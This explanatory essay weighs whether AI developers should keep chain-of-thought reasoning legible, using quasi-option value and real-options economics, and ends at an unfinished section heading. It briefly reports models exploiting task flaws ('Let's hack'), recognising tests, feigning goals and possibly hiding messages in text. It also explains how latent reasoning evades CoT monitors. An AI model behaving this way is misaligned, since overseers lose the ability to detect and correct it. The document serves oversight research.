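# Valuing the Option to Keep AI Reasoning Legible

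## How AI models come to reason in readable text, and how that could end

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write a long text for their own use before answering a difficult question. In it they set out steps, try ideas and correct mistakes. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT. Most of it is ordinary language or code, so people can read it and monitoring programs can search it for signs of trouble. Reasoning is legible if a person or a monitoring program can read and largely understand it.

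Models do not need words to compute, though. Internally, they work on long lists of numbers and produce text only at the end of each round. Several research groups have built models that carry a multi-step argument forward in the numbers instead. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and nobody can yet read it reliably. Such designs could make models more capable or cheaper to run, but they also weaken a means of oversight, and a developer who adopts one may find it hard to go back. The developer therefore has to choose between adopting the design now and waiting while people learn whether it is safe. Economists have a theory for such choices that can be used to quantify the value of waiting.

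### What a model can do in one pass

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model mixes in what it has already computed about earlier tokens, then transforms the result. After the last layer, it produces a probability for every possible next token. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one.

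The developer fixes the number of layers, called the model's depth, when designing the model. Each layer can use only what the layers beneath it have produced, so depth limits how many dependent steps the model can work through in one pass. A pass does an enormous amount of work in parallel but rather little in sequence.

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils, throws out 57 broken ones and shares the rest equally among 9 classes. There were 14 × 24 = 336 pencils, 336 − 57 = 279 remain, and each class gets 279 ÷ 9 = 31. Each step needs the result of the one before. A model that must answer immediately has to do all three steps in order during a single pass through its layers. If it can write first, it can write down "14 × 24 = 336". The next pass then starts at the bottom layer with 336 already in the text, and can use every layer for the remaining steps. *What's neuralese and why is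 everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares these notes to the working that people jot down when they do a hard maths problem.

A large modern model could probably do the pencil sum without notes, but any fixed stack of layers will be too short for a long enough chain of dependent steps, and small models reach that limit sooner. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an old and small model, on school word problems of about this kind. It got 42.9% of the test problems right when it learned to write out its steps, compared with 16.5% when it learned from questions and answers alone.

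Mathematical proofs also support this limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. If the same model writes T intermediate steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In *Ceiling of a Task*, Fan and Xiao (2026) proved that replacing the chain of thought with filler, or with a restatement of the question, reduces accuracy to the best that a shallow computation could achieve, which is chance on the most strictly serial tasks. The proof applies to every transformer, regardless of how it was trained. In their experiments, both small transformers and openly available reasoning models behaved as predicted.

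Within a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It returns to the bottom layer only as the token the model has just written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by about forty researchers, argues that a long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

### Why the text is readable, and what overseers do with it

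None of this guarantees that models will reason in English. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings and use them as a code. In practice models mostly don't, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict human writing and so picks up the human use of words. Later training can make the text less readable. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for right answers, which favours reasoning that helps the model reach them, whether or not anyone else can follow it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, judged that reinforcement learning had so far shaped the text less than pretraining had, but that much more of it might change this. Legibility is therefore largely a by-product of how developers currently build and train models.

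Readable reasoning is a useful by-product because developers can monitor it. A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer's system can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that such monitors now commonly read a model's actions, its chain of thought, or both. Models can be surprisingly explicit in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues listed cases in which a model about to exploit a flaw in its task wrote "Let's hack", and one in which a model explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. The reasoning can also show that a model has recognised it is being tested, which makes the test result a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere,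 or that it is pretending to hold goals its developers would like.

How much an overseer can rely on a model's written reasoning depends on why the model writes it. The model may need to write because the task is too long for one pass, or it may write only because it acquired the tendency in training. Korbak and colleagues called these necessity and propensity. If a harmful plan needs long reasoning, and long reasoning needs text, then some of the reasoning behind the plan must appear in the text, though the incriminating part may not. When the model writes only out of propensity, a monitor will still catch some problems, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A new architecture that lets a model reason at length without writing removes the necessity, though the propensity may last for a while.

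### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the overseer can see. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it broadly enough to include actions and outputs as well as reasoning. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model finds the number 31 in an answer key and then writes out the three pencil calculations as if it had done them. The text is unfaithful, but a monitor can still catch the cheating if the model also mentions that it opened the answer key.

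Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that the two did not go together in their experiments. They had models look for security holes in computer code and located a pattern in one model's internal numbers that accompanied its written statement that a hole existed. Erasing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while erasing random patterns changed between 5 and 11, which is modest evidence that the written step played some part in the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly. Marking every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. A human expert given the same material agreed much more closely with the human graders, so the material contained the necessary information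 and the jury failed to use it.

In a companion study, the models answered factual questions, some with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, though seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is weak evidence that the text was useful. The samples are small, and a better jury might have passed. Still, for a developer deciding what legible reasoning is worth, monitorability is the property to value, because the benefit of the text is the ability to detect bad behaviour. Tests of faithfulness are at best a proxy for this ability.

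### How reasoning leaves the text

The most direct way to take reasoning out of words is to skip the step that turns it into text. Each ordinary pass through a model ends with a list of numbers, and reducing that list to a single token discards most of the information in it. Hao and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, built a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", that avoids this loss. The model switches between a language mode, in which it writes as usual, and a latent mode, in which the list itself becomes the next input.

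To teach GPT-2 to do this, they started with written solutions and replaced the steps one at a time, beginning with the first, with one or two continuous thoughts each. In the pencil sum, the multiplication would be replaced first, then the subtraction, until the model went from question to answer with no visible working. The training scored only the remaining text, so it pushed the continuous thoughts to be useful for what came next, not to be compressed copies of the steps they replaced.

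The question, the answer and any steps still in words remain readable, and some of the rest can be guessed. When Hao and colleagues translated Coconut's first continuous thought on a word problem back into tokens, the result often matched an intermediate value in the calculation. But a single thought could hold several candidate steps at once. In one logic puzzle, the model's leading option after the first thought had a weight of 0.33, but after the next thought the model put 0.87 on a continuation of a different option. An overseer who had relied on the first leading option would have picked the wrong branch. The model was tiny and had learned from human-written steps, which is about as favourable a case for the overseer as possible. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as readable only if its output consists of tokens that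 got their meaning from training on human-made material, and Coconut's thoughts do not meet that standard.

Recurrent depth is a less drastic change. The model still produces ordinary tokens but runs some of its layers several times before each one. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two layers at the bottom, four in the middle and two at the top. Looping the middle block 32 times gives the model an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops. The extra computing needs no extra parameters (the stored numbers that make up a model) and no special training examples, which is part of the appeal. Geiping and colleagues also thought it wasteful to reduce computing-heavy internal work to one word at a time.

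A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and everything it writes stays as readable as before, but it can do more computation between one word and the next. With enough loops, a model might finish the whole pencil sum before its first token, so it would not need the written working to reach the answer. This opacity is a matter of degree, since two hundred loops can hide more computation than two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring it by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. The evidence on oversight is mixed so far. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found that deeper looping reduced monitorability on some tasks, but did not find that looped models as a class were harder to monitor than comparable ordinary ones.

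Models could also stop using readable text to communicate with each other. Developers now run many copies of a model as a team of agents, which usually write to one another in plain language but could exchange internal states instead. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the safety research group Redwood Research, lists several forms this might take: agents could send each other raw numbers, share memories stored as numbers, or receive parts of one another's KV cache, the store of intermediate results a transformer keeps about text it has already processed. The proposal names no deployed system that works this way. In such a system, an overseer could still read what each agent writes and watch what it does, but couldn't read the messages that coordinate the agents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that shared memory has a further drawback,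 because its contents may come from any amount of earlier unseen computation, so there is no limit on how much reasoning lies behind them.

### The choice for developers

The joint paper of July 2025 was an attempt to get developers to think about such changes before making them. Its authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, universities, safety groups and the British institute. They called CoT monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity" and saw threats to it from new architectures and from training, through more reinforcement learning, direct grading of the reasoning text, and indirect pressure on that text from the grading of answers.

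Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build proper tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports released with new models) and use the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. A developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor and, if it deployed the model, record the decision. It might also return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if grading the reasoning made a model far better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, a developer could reasonably accept the loss. They also warned that unconditional promises to keep reasoning legible might rule out better safety methods.

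So they asked developers to weigh monitorability but didn't say how much capability a developer should give up to keep a given amount of it. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, repeated the warning that technical and commercial pressure could end the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning, and likewise treated its advice as one consideration among many. The matter became pressing in September 2026, when reports that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth alarmed safety researchers (Kahn, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026). TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) found co-authors of the joint paper on opposite sides of the argument.

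In the simplest case, a developer has a legible design that works and an opaque one that is more capable by some margin. It can adopt the opaque design now, or keep the legible one for, say, a year and reconsider once researchers know more about whether they can read latent reasoning, or oversee a model without reading it. Waiting means going without the extra capability for that year. Adopting the opaque design now has no extra downside if it proves safe, but possibly a large one if it doesn't and the developer cannot easily switch back.

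Experts interviewed for the AI Security Institute's 2026 report *Loss of oversight* disagreed about whether latent reasoning architectures will become dominant, so their capability advantage is uncertain too. Legible reasoning may also lose value even if a developer keeps it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they grow more intelligent, partly because better models can do more before they need to write anything down.

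## The economics of irreversible choices: quasi-option value and real options

Economists first put a value on waiting in the early 1970s, with dams, roads and forests in mind. The usual way to judge such projects was, and still is, cost-benefit analysis. An analyst estimates the gains and losses in each future year, gives less weight to later ones (discounting), and adds them up to get the project's net present value. If the size of a future gain is uncertain, the analyst normally uses its average and recommends the project if the total is above zero.

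Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner's choice to develop or preserve a tract of wild land. Development would be permanent, while the value of the wild land would become clearer with time. In the same year Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers concluded that replacing uncertain values with their averages favours the irreversible step too much. Henry called this the irreversibility effect, and the name is still used. An AI developer choosing between a legible and an opaque design faces the same kind of choice, but the argument is easier to follow with the land example.

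### A valley to drain or keep

Suppose a county owns a marshy valley and could drain it for farming, which would destroy the marsh permanently. Over the first ten years, farming would bring in $4 million more than leaving the valley alone. After that, the farmland would be worth a further $30 million. There is an even chance that one of the valley's wild plants will prove useful in medicine, in which case the undrained valley would be worth $50 million after ten years. Otherwise it would be worth nothing. Botanists are studying the plants and will have the answer before the ten years are up. All these sums are present values.

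An analyst who works with averages puts the later value of the undrained valley at $25 million, the average of $50 million and zero. Farmland would be worth more, at $30 million, so the analyst concludes that the county should drain the valley at some point. Draining it now brings in an extra $4 million, for a total of $34 million, compared with $30 million for draining it in ten years.

But the county can keep the valley for now and choose again in ten years, when it will know whether any of the plants are useful. If none are, it drains the valley and gets $30 million. If one is, it keeps the marsh and gets $50 million. The average is $40 million, $6 million more than from draining now.

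The analyst's mistake was to use the valley's average value, $25 million, which is not one of its possible values. The average hides that the county would act differently in the two cases. This mistake can only bias the analysis toward draining. Draining now is worth $34 million in both calculations, because it leaves nothing to decide later, while the value of keeping the valley rises from $30 million to $40 million once the later decision can depend on the botanists' answer. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, by Mäler and Fisher, shows for the general two-period version of this problem that the prospect of new information can turn a decision to develop now into a decision to preserve, but never the reverse.

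### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the amount missing from the analyst's sum quasi-option value. The cleanest definition comes from Michael Hanemann, who examined the idea in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). Write V̂(0) for the value of preserving the land now when the later decision can use new information, and V(0) for the value of preserving it now when the later decision cannot. The zero stands for no development in the first period. Then

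QOV = V̂(0) − V(0).

For the valley this is 40 − 30 = $10 million. Whatever the land yields in the first period appears in both terms and cancels, so the formula depends only on what happens later. With K for the later value of the land if the owner keeps it wild, and D for its later value if the owner develops it,

QOV = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term the owner finds out and then chooses. In the second the owner chooses and then finds out.

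Quasi-option value can never be negative. Whatever the outcome, the larger of K and D is at least as large as either one, so its average must be at least as large as both the average of K and the average of D.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the quantity as a notional tax on development. Charge the analyst $10 million for draining the valley now, and the $34 million falls to $24 million, which is less than the $30 million for waiting. The analyst, still using averages, now reaches the right answer. Put another way, the county should drain the valley at once only if the first ten years of farming would bring in more than $10 million. If they would bring in $12 million, draining now is correct, even though it is irreversible and the botanists are about to report. The quasi-option value is still $10 million in that case; it just isn't large enough to decide the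 matter. (The comparison takes this simple form only when developed land is worth more than wild land on average. If wild land is worth more, the averages already favour keeping it, and the analyst must count that too.)

Another economist, Freeman, had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net advantage of preserving, which can be negative. They agreed with him, though, that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit of the marsh, like flood control or birdwatching. It corrects a calculation that used averages, so an analyst who has already let the later decision depend on new information would count it twice by adding it.

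Quasi-option value also differs from the most the county should pay the botanists. If no answer were coming, the county would drain the valley now and get $34 million. With the answer coming, it gets $40 million, so the answer is worth $6 million to it, less than the quasi-option value of $10 million. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) call quasi-option value a conditional value of information, because it measures what the information is worth to an owner who has already decided to wait. This conditional value is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information.

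The size of quasi-option value varies a good deal in practice. Fisher and Hanemann studied the case of a wild perennial relative of maize that botanists had found in the Mexican mountains in the 1970s. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would yield anything for American agriculture, with a best case of $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing the land would pay, with a best case of $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. Even with such poor odds for preservation, the quasi-option value was $328 million. Some of the inputs were invented, so the figure illustrates the method but provides little information about maize.

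Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1996) used more realistic data, from Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. They divided the park and its surroundings into four plots and asked which to preserve, use lightly or convert to farms and eucalyptus plantations over three twelve-year periods. Mäler and Fisher report that the option value was only 1.6% of the total value of the land. Yet including it changed the decision on one plot, which the method of averages would have converted, halving the local parkland. An option value can change a decision when it is large compared with the gap between the alternatives, so even a small one can matter if they are close.

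### Real options and the investment threshold

A second group of economists reached similar conclusions through finance. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated an investment opportunity in the same way. A firm that could build a factory has the option to acquire it for the cost of construction, and it uses up that option when it builds. The true cost of building now is therefore the construction cost plus the value of the option, which the ordinary net present value rule leaves out.

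In Dixit and Pindyck's basic model, the value of the finished project, X, changes continuously and at random, as a share price does. The firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to get the project, and it should wait to invest until X reaches some trigger value. To find the trigger, Dixit and Pindyck first showed that the option to invest is worth AXᵝ, where A and β are constants and β is greater than 1. So if the project's value rises by 1%, the option's value rises by about β%.

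Two conditions then fix the trigger, and Mäler and Fisher set out both. At the trigger the firm is indifferent between holding the option and using it, so the option must be worth exactly X − I. The two values must also be rising at the same rate there, since otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. This second condition makes the option worth X/β at the trigger. Setting X/β equal to X − I gives

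X = β/(β − 1) × I.

Because β is greater than 1, the fraction is too, and the firm should wait until the project is worth more than it costs by a definite margin. The size of the margin depends on three things, which enter through the equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − y)β − r = 0.

Here σ is the volatility of the project's value, or the typical size of its random yearly percentage swings. r is the discount rate, and y is the yearly return the firm forgoes by not yet having the project, such as the profits the factory would have earned. With r and y both at 4% a year, the trigger depends on volatility as follows.

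| Yearly volatility (σ) | β | Value at which to invest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 times the cost |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 times the cost |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 times the cost |

Greater uncertainty raises the trigger because a firm that waits is protected from falls in the project's value but can still profit from rises. If the value falls, the firm doesn't build, and it loses nothing more however far the value falls. Larger swings make this protection more valuable. A larger forgone return, y, lowers the trigger. With volatility at 20%, raising y from 4% to 8% lowers the trigger from twice the cost to 1.39 times the cost. A higher discount rate raises the trigger because waiting also delays paying the project's cost.

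Jon Conrad applied this kind of model in 1997 to the Headwaters Forest, a stand of old redwoods in northern California. Felling the trees was irreversible and would bring in $550 million. Leaving them standing provided recreation and other benefits each year, which Conrad assumed would follow visitor numbers at a nearby national park. Those numbers had grown by about 5% a year, with a volatility of 10%. At a discount rate of 6%, someone who ignored the option would fell the forest as soon as the yearly benefits dropped below $5.5 million, the level at which leaving it standing for ever is worth $550 million. In Conrad's model, the trigger is $5.0 million, or $4.0 million if the volatility is 20%. So the more uncertain the future benefits are, the further yearly benefits must fall before felling makes sense. The discount rate matters at least as much, since at 5% felling is never optimal in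 the model.

### How the two values differ

Economists have called both quantities "option value", and Fisher himself argued in 2000 that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they were not, and Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) worked out the general relation between them. The valley example is enough to show that relation.

| The county's plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Drain now | $34 million |
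| Keep the valley and never drain it | $25 million |
| Keep it now, and settle the later use without new information | $30 million |
| Keep it now, and decide after the botanists report | $40 million |

Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, $10 million. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the best the county can do if it is free to wait and learn, minus the best it can do if it must choose now or never, which is 40 − 34 = $6 million. It therefore includes whatever the county would gain or lose by postponing the decision without learning anything. Mensink and Requate called this part the pure postponement value. Here it is −$4 million, because draining the valley in ten years instead of now forfeits that much farm income. Adding it to the quasi-option value gives the Dixit–Pindyck value, 10 − 4 = $6 million.

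Postponement can also bring a gain. Suppose drainage machinery is about to become much cheaper, so that draining now would lose $2 million over the first ten years compared with leaving the valley alone. Draining now is then worth $28 million, the pure postponement value is +$2 million, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is $12 million. Quasi-option value is still $10 million, because the value of the botanists' answer has not changed.

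Traeger also showed that comparing quasi-option value directly with net present value can give the wrong answer. The net present value of draining the valley is its advantage over never draining it, 34 − 25 = $9 million. This is less than the quasi-option value of $10 million, so the comparison correctly favors waiting. If the first ten years of farming bring in $6 million instead of $4 million, the net present value rises to $11 million and the comparison favors draining now. But draining now is then worth only $36 million, while waiting is still worth $40 million. The comparison leaves out the value of being able to drain the valley later, which exists even without new information. Traeger calls this value, here $5 million (30 − 25), the simple option value. The correct rule is to go ahead now only if net present value exceeds the sum of the two option values, here $15 million.

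Both approaches lead to the same decision when applied correctly. The Dixit–Pindyck value is quicker to use, since a positive value means waiting is better. But it falls to zero as soon as acting now becomes the better choice, and it combines the value of learning with the effects of everything else that changes over time. Quasi-option value isolates the value of learning, so it is more useful for estimating what research during the delay is worth.

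### The bad news principle

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, uses the same reasoning to explain why business investment sometimes collapses. Under its rule, which is based on regret, an investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that news will soon reveal the commitment to have been a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. In the valley, the chance of finding a useful plant is a half, and if one is found after the county has committed, the county will have farmland worth $30 million instead of a marsh worth $50 million. The expected regret is half of that $20 million difference, or $10 million, while delay costs only $4 million, so the county should wait.

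This rule does not depend on good news. Suppose the farmland would be worth $130 million instead of $30 million if the plants turn out to be useless. Draining now is then worth 4 + ½ × 130 + ½ × 30 = $84 million, and waiting is worth ½ × 130 + ½ × 50 = $90 million. The project now has a net present value of $59 million, but waiting is still better by the same $6 million. If the plants are useless, the county will drain the valley and collect the $130 million under either plan, so the extra money favours neither. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, found that this holds in richer models too. For instance, a government can cap a firm's profits in very good years without changing the point at which the firm should invest, provided the cap affects only profits above that point.

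"Bad" here means bad for the irreversible step. Discovering a medicinal plant would be good news for most people, but it would count against having drained the marsh.

Bernanke's expected mistake and Hanemann's quasi-option value are both $10 million in the original example, but they can differ. If a useful plant would make the marsh worth $70 million, the expected mistake from draining rises to $20 million, while quasi-option value rises only to $15 million. The marsh is now worth $35 million on average, more than the farmland, so even an analyst using averages would keep it in the later period, and that analyst's calculation already includes the other $5 million.

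To show how this affects a whole economy, Bernanke imagined an energy-importing country that suddenly faces a cartel of suppliers. Firms can build energy-intensive or energy-saving factories, and the right choice depends on whether the cartel lasts. Either kind may look better than holding cash, yet many firms will build neither until they know whether it will last. Experiments suggest that people respond to such situations roughly as the theory recommends. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions. *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* reports that both students and traders behaved broadly in line with the model.

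### An older meaning of option value

Burton Weisbrod had introduced the term "option value" in 1964 in a different sense. He pointed out that people who might someday visit a national park could be willing to pay to keep it open. Later economists defined his option value as the difference between what a person would pay now for guaranteed access and the average benefit they expect from it. If a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit, and the visit would be worth $40 to her, her average benefit is $20. If she would pay $23 now for guaranteed access, the extra $3 is her option value.

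That $3 is a kind of insurance premium. It depends on how she feels about risk and can be negative. Mäler and Fisher trace its sign to how the benefits vary with people's incomes and with what money is worth to them at the time. Quasi-option value, by contrast, does not require risk aversion. Every figure for the valley assumed a county that cares only about average outcomes, and Bernanke noted that his results hold even for investors who like risk. A cautious county might have further reasons to keep its marsh, but the $10 million does not include them.

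### What the theory requires

Waiting has this extra value only if the step is hard to reverse, its consequences are uncertain, and information about them will arrive in time for the decision-maker to use it. CGO's *Regulatory real options* quotes much the same conditions from Dixit and Pindyck: a cost that the investor cannot fully recover, uncertain rewards, and some freedom over timing.

People tend to forget that waiting must bring information. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, however great it is. If the botanists had only a 40% chance of finishing within ten years, their work would be worth 0.4 × 10 = $4 million to a county that waited, exactly the cost of waiting. If the chance were any lower, the county should drain the valley now. The information must also be able to change the decision. If a useful plant would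 make the marsh worth only $28 million, the county would drain it whatever the botanists found, and quasi-option value would be zero.

The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. The botanists can study the plants while the marsh stays as it is. Fisher and Hanemann contrasted this sort of case with oil off the coast of California, where drilling may be the only way to find out how much is there. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development gets stronger, and it matters how much they need to develop and whether they can do it in part. The results above assume an all-or-nothing choice, and Hanemann found that some of them need changing when an owner can develop a little at a time.

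Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an online forum, suggests judging it by how far the effects of a step would fade on their own and how far people could undo them. Suppose the county could pay to restore the marsh after draining it. If restoration costs less than $8 million, the county should drain the valley now, take the farm income and restore the marsh if the botanists find something. If it costs between $8 million and $20 million, the county should wait, though if it had already drained the valley and the botanists found something, it would still pay for restoration. Above $20 million, restoration would cost more than it gained, so a drained valley would stay drained even though engineers knew how to restore the marsh.

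## Step one: judge whether the change could be undone

In the valley example, the county should drain the marsh at once if restoring it later would cost less than $8 million, and wait if it would cost more. The corresponding figure for an AI developer is the reversal cost, R, which is what it would have to pay to return to legible reasoning after adopting an opaque architecture. If R is small, the developer can adopt the opaque architecture now for the extra capability and switch back if the design turns out badly.

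Let c be the developer's gain from adopting now instead of waiting, p the chance that it later learns the design is unsafe, and L the loss from keeping an unsafe design for good. After bad news, the developer either pays R or puts up with L, whichever is less. So waiting is better when

p × min(R, L) > c.

In the valley, p was ½, c was $4 million and L was $20 million, so the threshold, c/p, was $8 million. If L is large, the developer only needs to estimate R well enough to tell whether it is above or below c/p. R leaves out any harm an unsafe model does before people notice. Going back doesn't undo that harm, so the developer should subtract its expected size from c.

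### What going back would cost

R includes only extra spending. A developer that already planned to train a new model next spring should count the additional cost of making that model legible, not the cost of the whole training run.

That additional cost depends on how long the developer has been using the opaque design. If it kept the parameters of its last legible model, it can redeploy that model in days, but customers will get an old model. A competitive replacement needs a new training run, and developers choose the settings for large runs by doing many smaller ones. After two years of tuning an opaque design, the developer would have to repeat much of that work for the legible one. Redwood Research similarly points out that dropping an unmonitorable architecture is cheaper early in research and development.

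A developer could build the new legible model more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the opaque model's outputs. But Sheffield and colleagues warn that the new model could inherit skills it would not have learned on its own, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Its reasoning would then be in English again but less informative than before. A developer that wants its oversight back may therefore have to avoid distillation and pay more.

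A looped transformer performs the same kinds of calculation as an ordinary one, so existing chips can run it, and most of the changes are in the software that trains and serves it. Chips could become a problem later, because looping does more calculation with each stored parameter. A chip designer who expected everyone to use looping might include less memory, making the chips poorly suited to large ordinary models. One developer adopting looping is unlikely to change chip design that much, but the whole industry adopting it might.

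A developer that goes back alone may also lose customers to rivals with stronger opaque models, and it should count the profit it loses until it catches up. If all developers go back together, users lose some capability but no developer falls behind the others, so most of this cost disappears.

Agents and stored memories could be harder to deal with. If a customer's agents have spent two years saving memories as internal numbers, a legible model can't read those memories. The developer could have the old model write them out in words, but nobody could easily check that the translation was complete. A developer that frequently replaces its models already has a reason to keep a copy in text, because a new opaque model might not be able to read its predecessor's memories either.

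Finally, people would lose practice at reading reasoning. Monitoring programs and test sets need updating as models change, and experienced investigators need to keep their skills current. A company that had abandoned legible reasoning on its own could rebuild its team by hiring from rivals or borrowing published methods, but it would have far less to draw on if every other company had abandoned it too.

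The figures below are invented, but they show how a developer might add up the costs for two designs, each after two years of use.

| Component | Light looping | Internal memories that customers' agents rely on | If the whole industry goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining beyond planned runs | $100 million | $600 million | Every developer still pays |
| Software and chips | $20 million | $300 million | Higher, since chip makers must change course too |
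| Lost users and rank | $150 million | $900 million | Mostly disappears |
| Agents and memories | $0 | $500 million | Higher if different firms' agents share a format |
| Skill in reading reasoning | $10 million | $200 million | Higher, with nobody to learn from |
| Total for one developer | $280 million | $2,500 million | |

Suppose adopting either design now is worth $100 million and the chance of bad news is 20%. The threshold, c/p, is then $500 million. On these figures, the developer should adopt light looping and wait on internal memories, even though the two designs are equally likely to prove unsafe.

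### The case for lock-in, and against it

Economists have studied how an industry can get stuck with a technology, a process they call path dependence. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as its example. Typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought them because typists knew how to use them. David attributed the lock-in to three conditions: the parts of the system had to fit together, the system became cheaper per user as it spread, and people could not easily convert their investment in it to another use. AI models could meet all three if developers build tools, chips and agents around an opaque design.

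Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models this idea. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Each buyer has a preference, but also gains from every earlier buyer of the same technology. Suppose some buyers value legible models by 10 points more than opaque ones, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point. Once opaque models are more than 10 adopters ahead, even these buyers choose opaque, and so does everyone after them. A few chance early choices may have decided the outcome. There are few leading AI developers, but their customers and toolmakers are adopters too.

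Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI research. It argues that an idea wins out if it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until chips built for video games filled the gap. Legible reasoning currently benefits because the industry has optimised its equipment for transformers that produce one token at a time, but it could lose that advantage if the equipment changed.

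The safety researcher Alex Mallen has applied the argument to latent reasoning. He expects that models able to reason privately for a long time would learn concepts people don't have, and that teams of agents would communicate in internal numbers because that is more efficient. Companies would then lose a great deal by returning to models that think in natural language. His forecast is plausible, but it concerns designs much more advanced than any that developers are known to have released.

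There are good reasons to doubt that lock-in would come quickly. Even the keyboard example is disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), found little reliable evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better, so the world may not have lost much by keeping QWERTY. AI developers also replace their products far more often than typists switch keyboard layouts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers its successors, eleven weeks later. But a new release may reuse much of the previous model's pretraining, so frequent releases don't prove that developers can change architecture every few months.

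Loops are also fairly easy to add. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish and colleagues (2025) turned ordinary models into looped ones through further training, gradually raising the number of loops. On mathematics, this worked better than training the original models further with the same amount of computing. This supports waiting, because a developer that keeps its models' reasoning legible now can add loops later without training a new model from scratch.

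Whoever runs a looped model can often choose fewer loops, but a model that learned to use many performs badly with very few. The looped model that Geiping and colleagues built solves almost no school maths problems with a single loop. A developer would probably need to retrain such a model to write down the steps it used to do internally. Coconut's continuous thoughts are harder to undo because they replace the written steps, so turning them off leaves the model without its intermediate steps.

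So lock-in looks weak when one developer uses light looping, and much stronger when a whole industry uses internal memories and messages. To estimate R, a developer has to know where its design falls between these two cases.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

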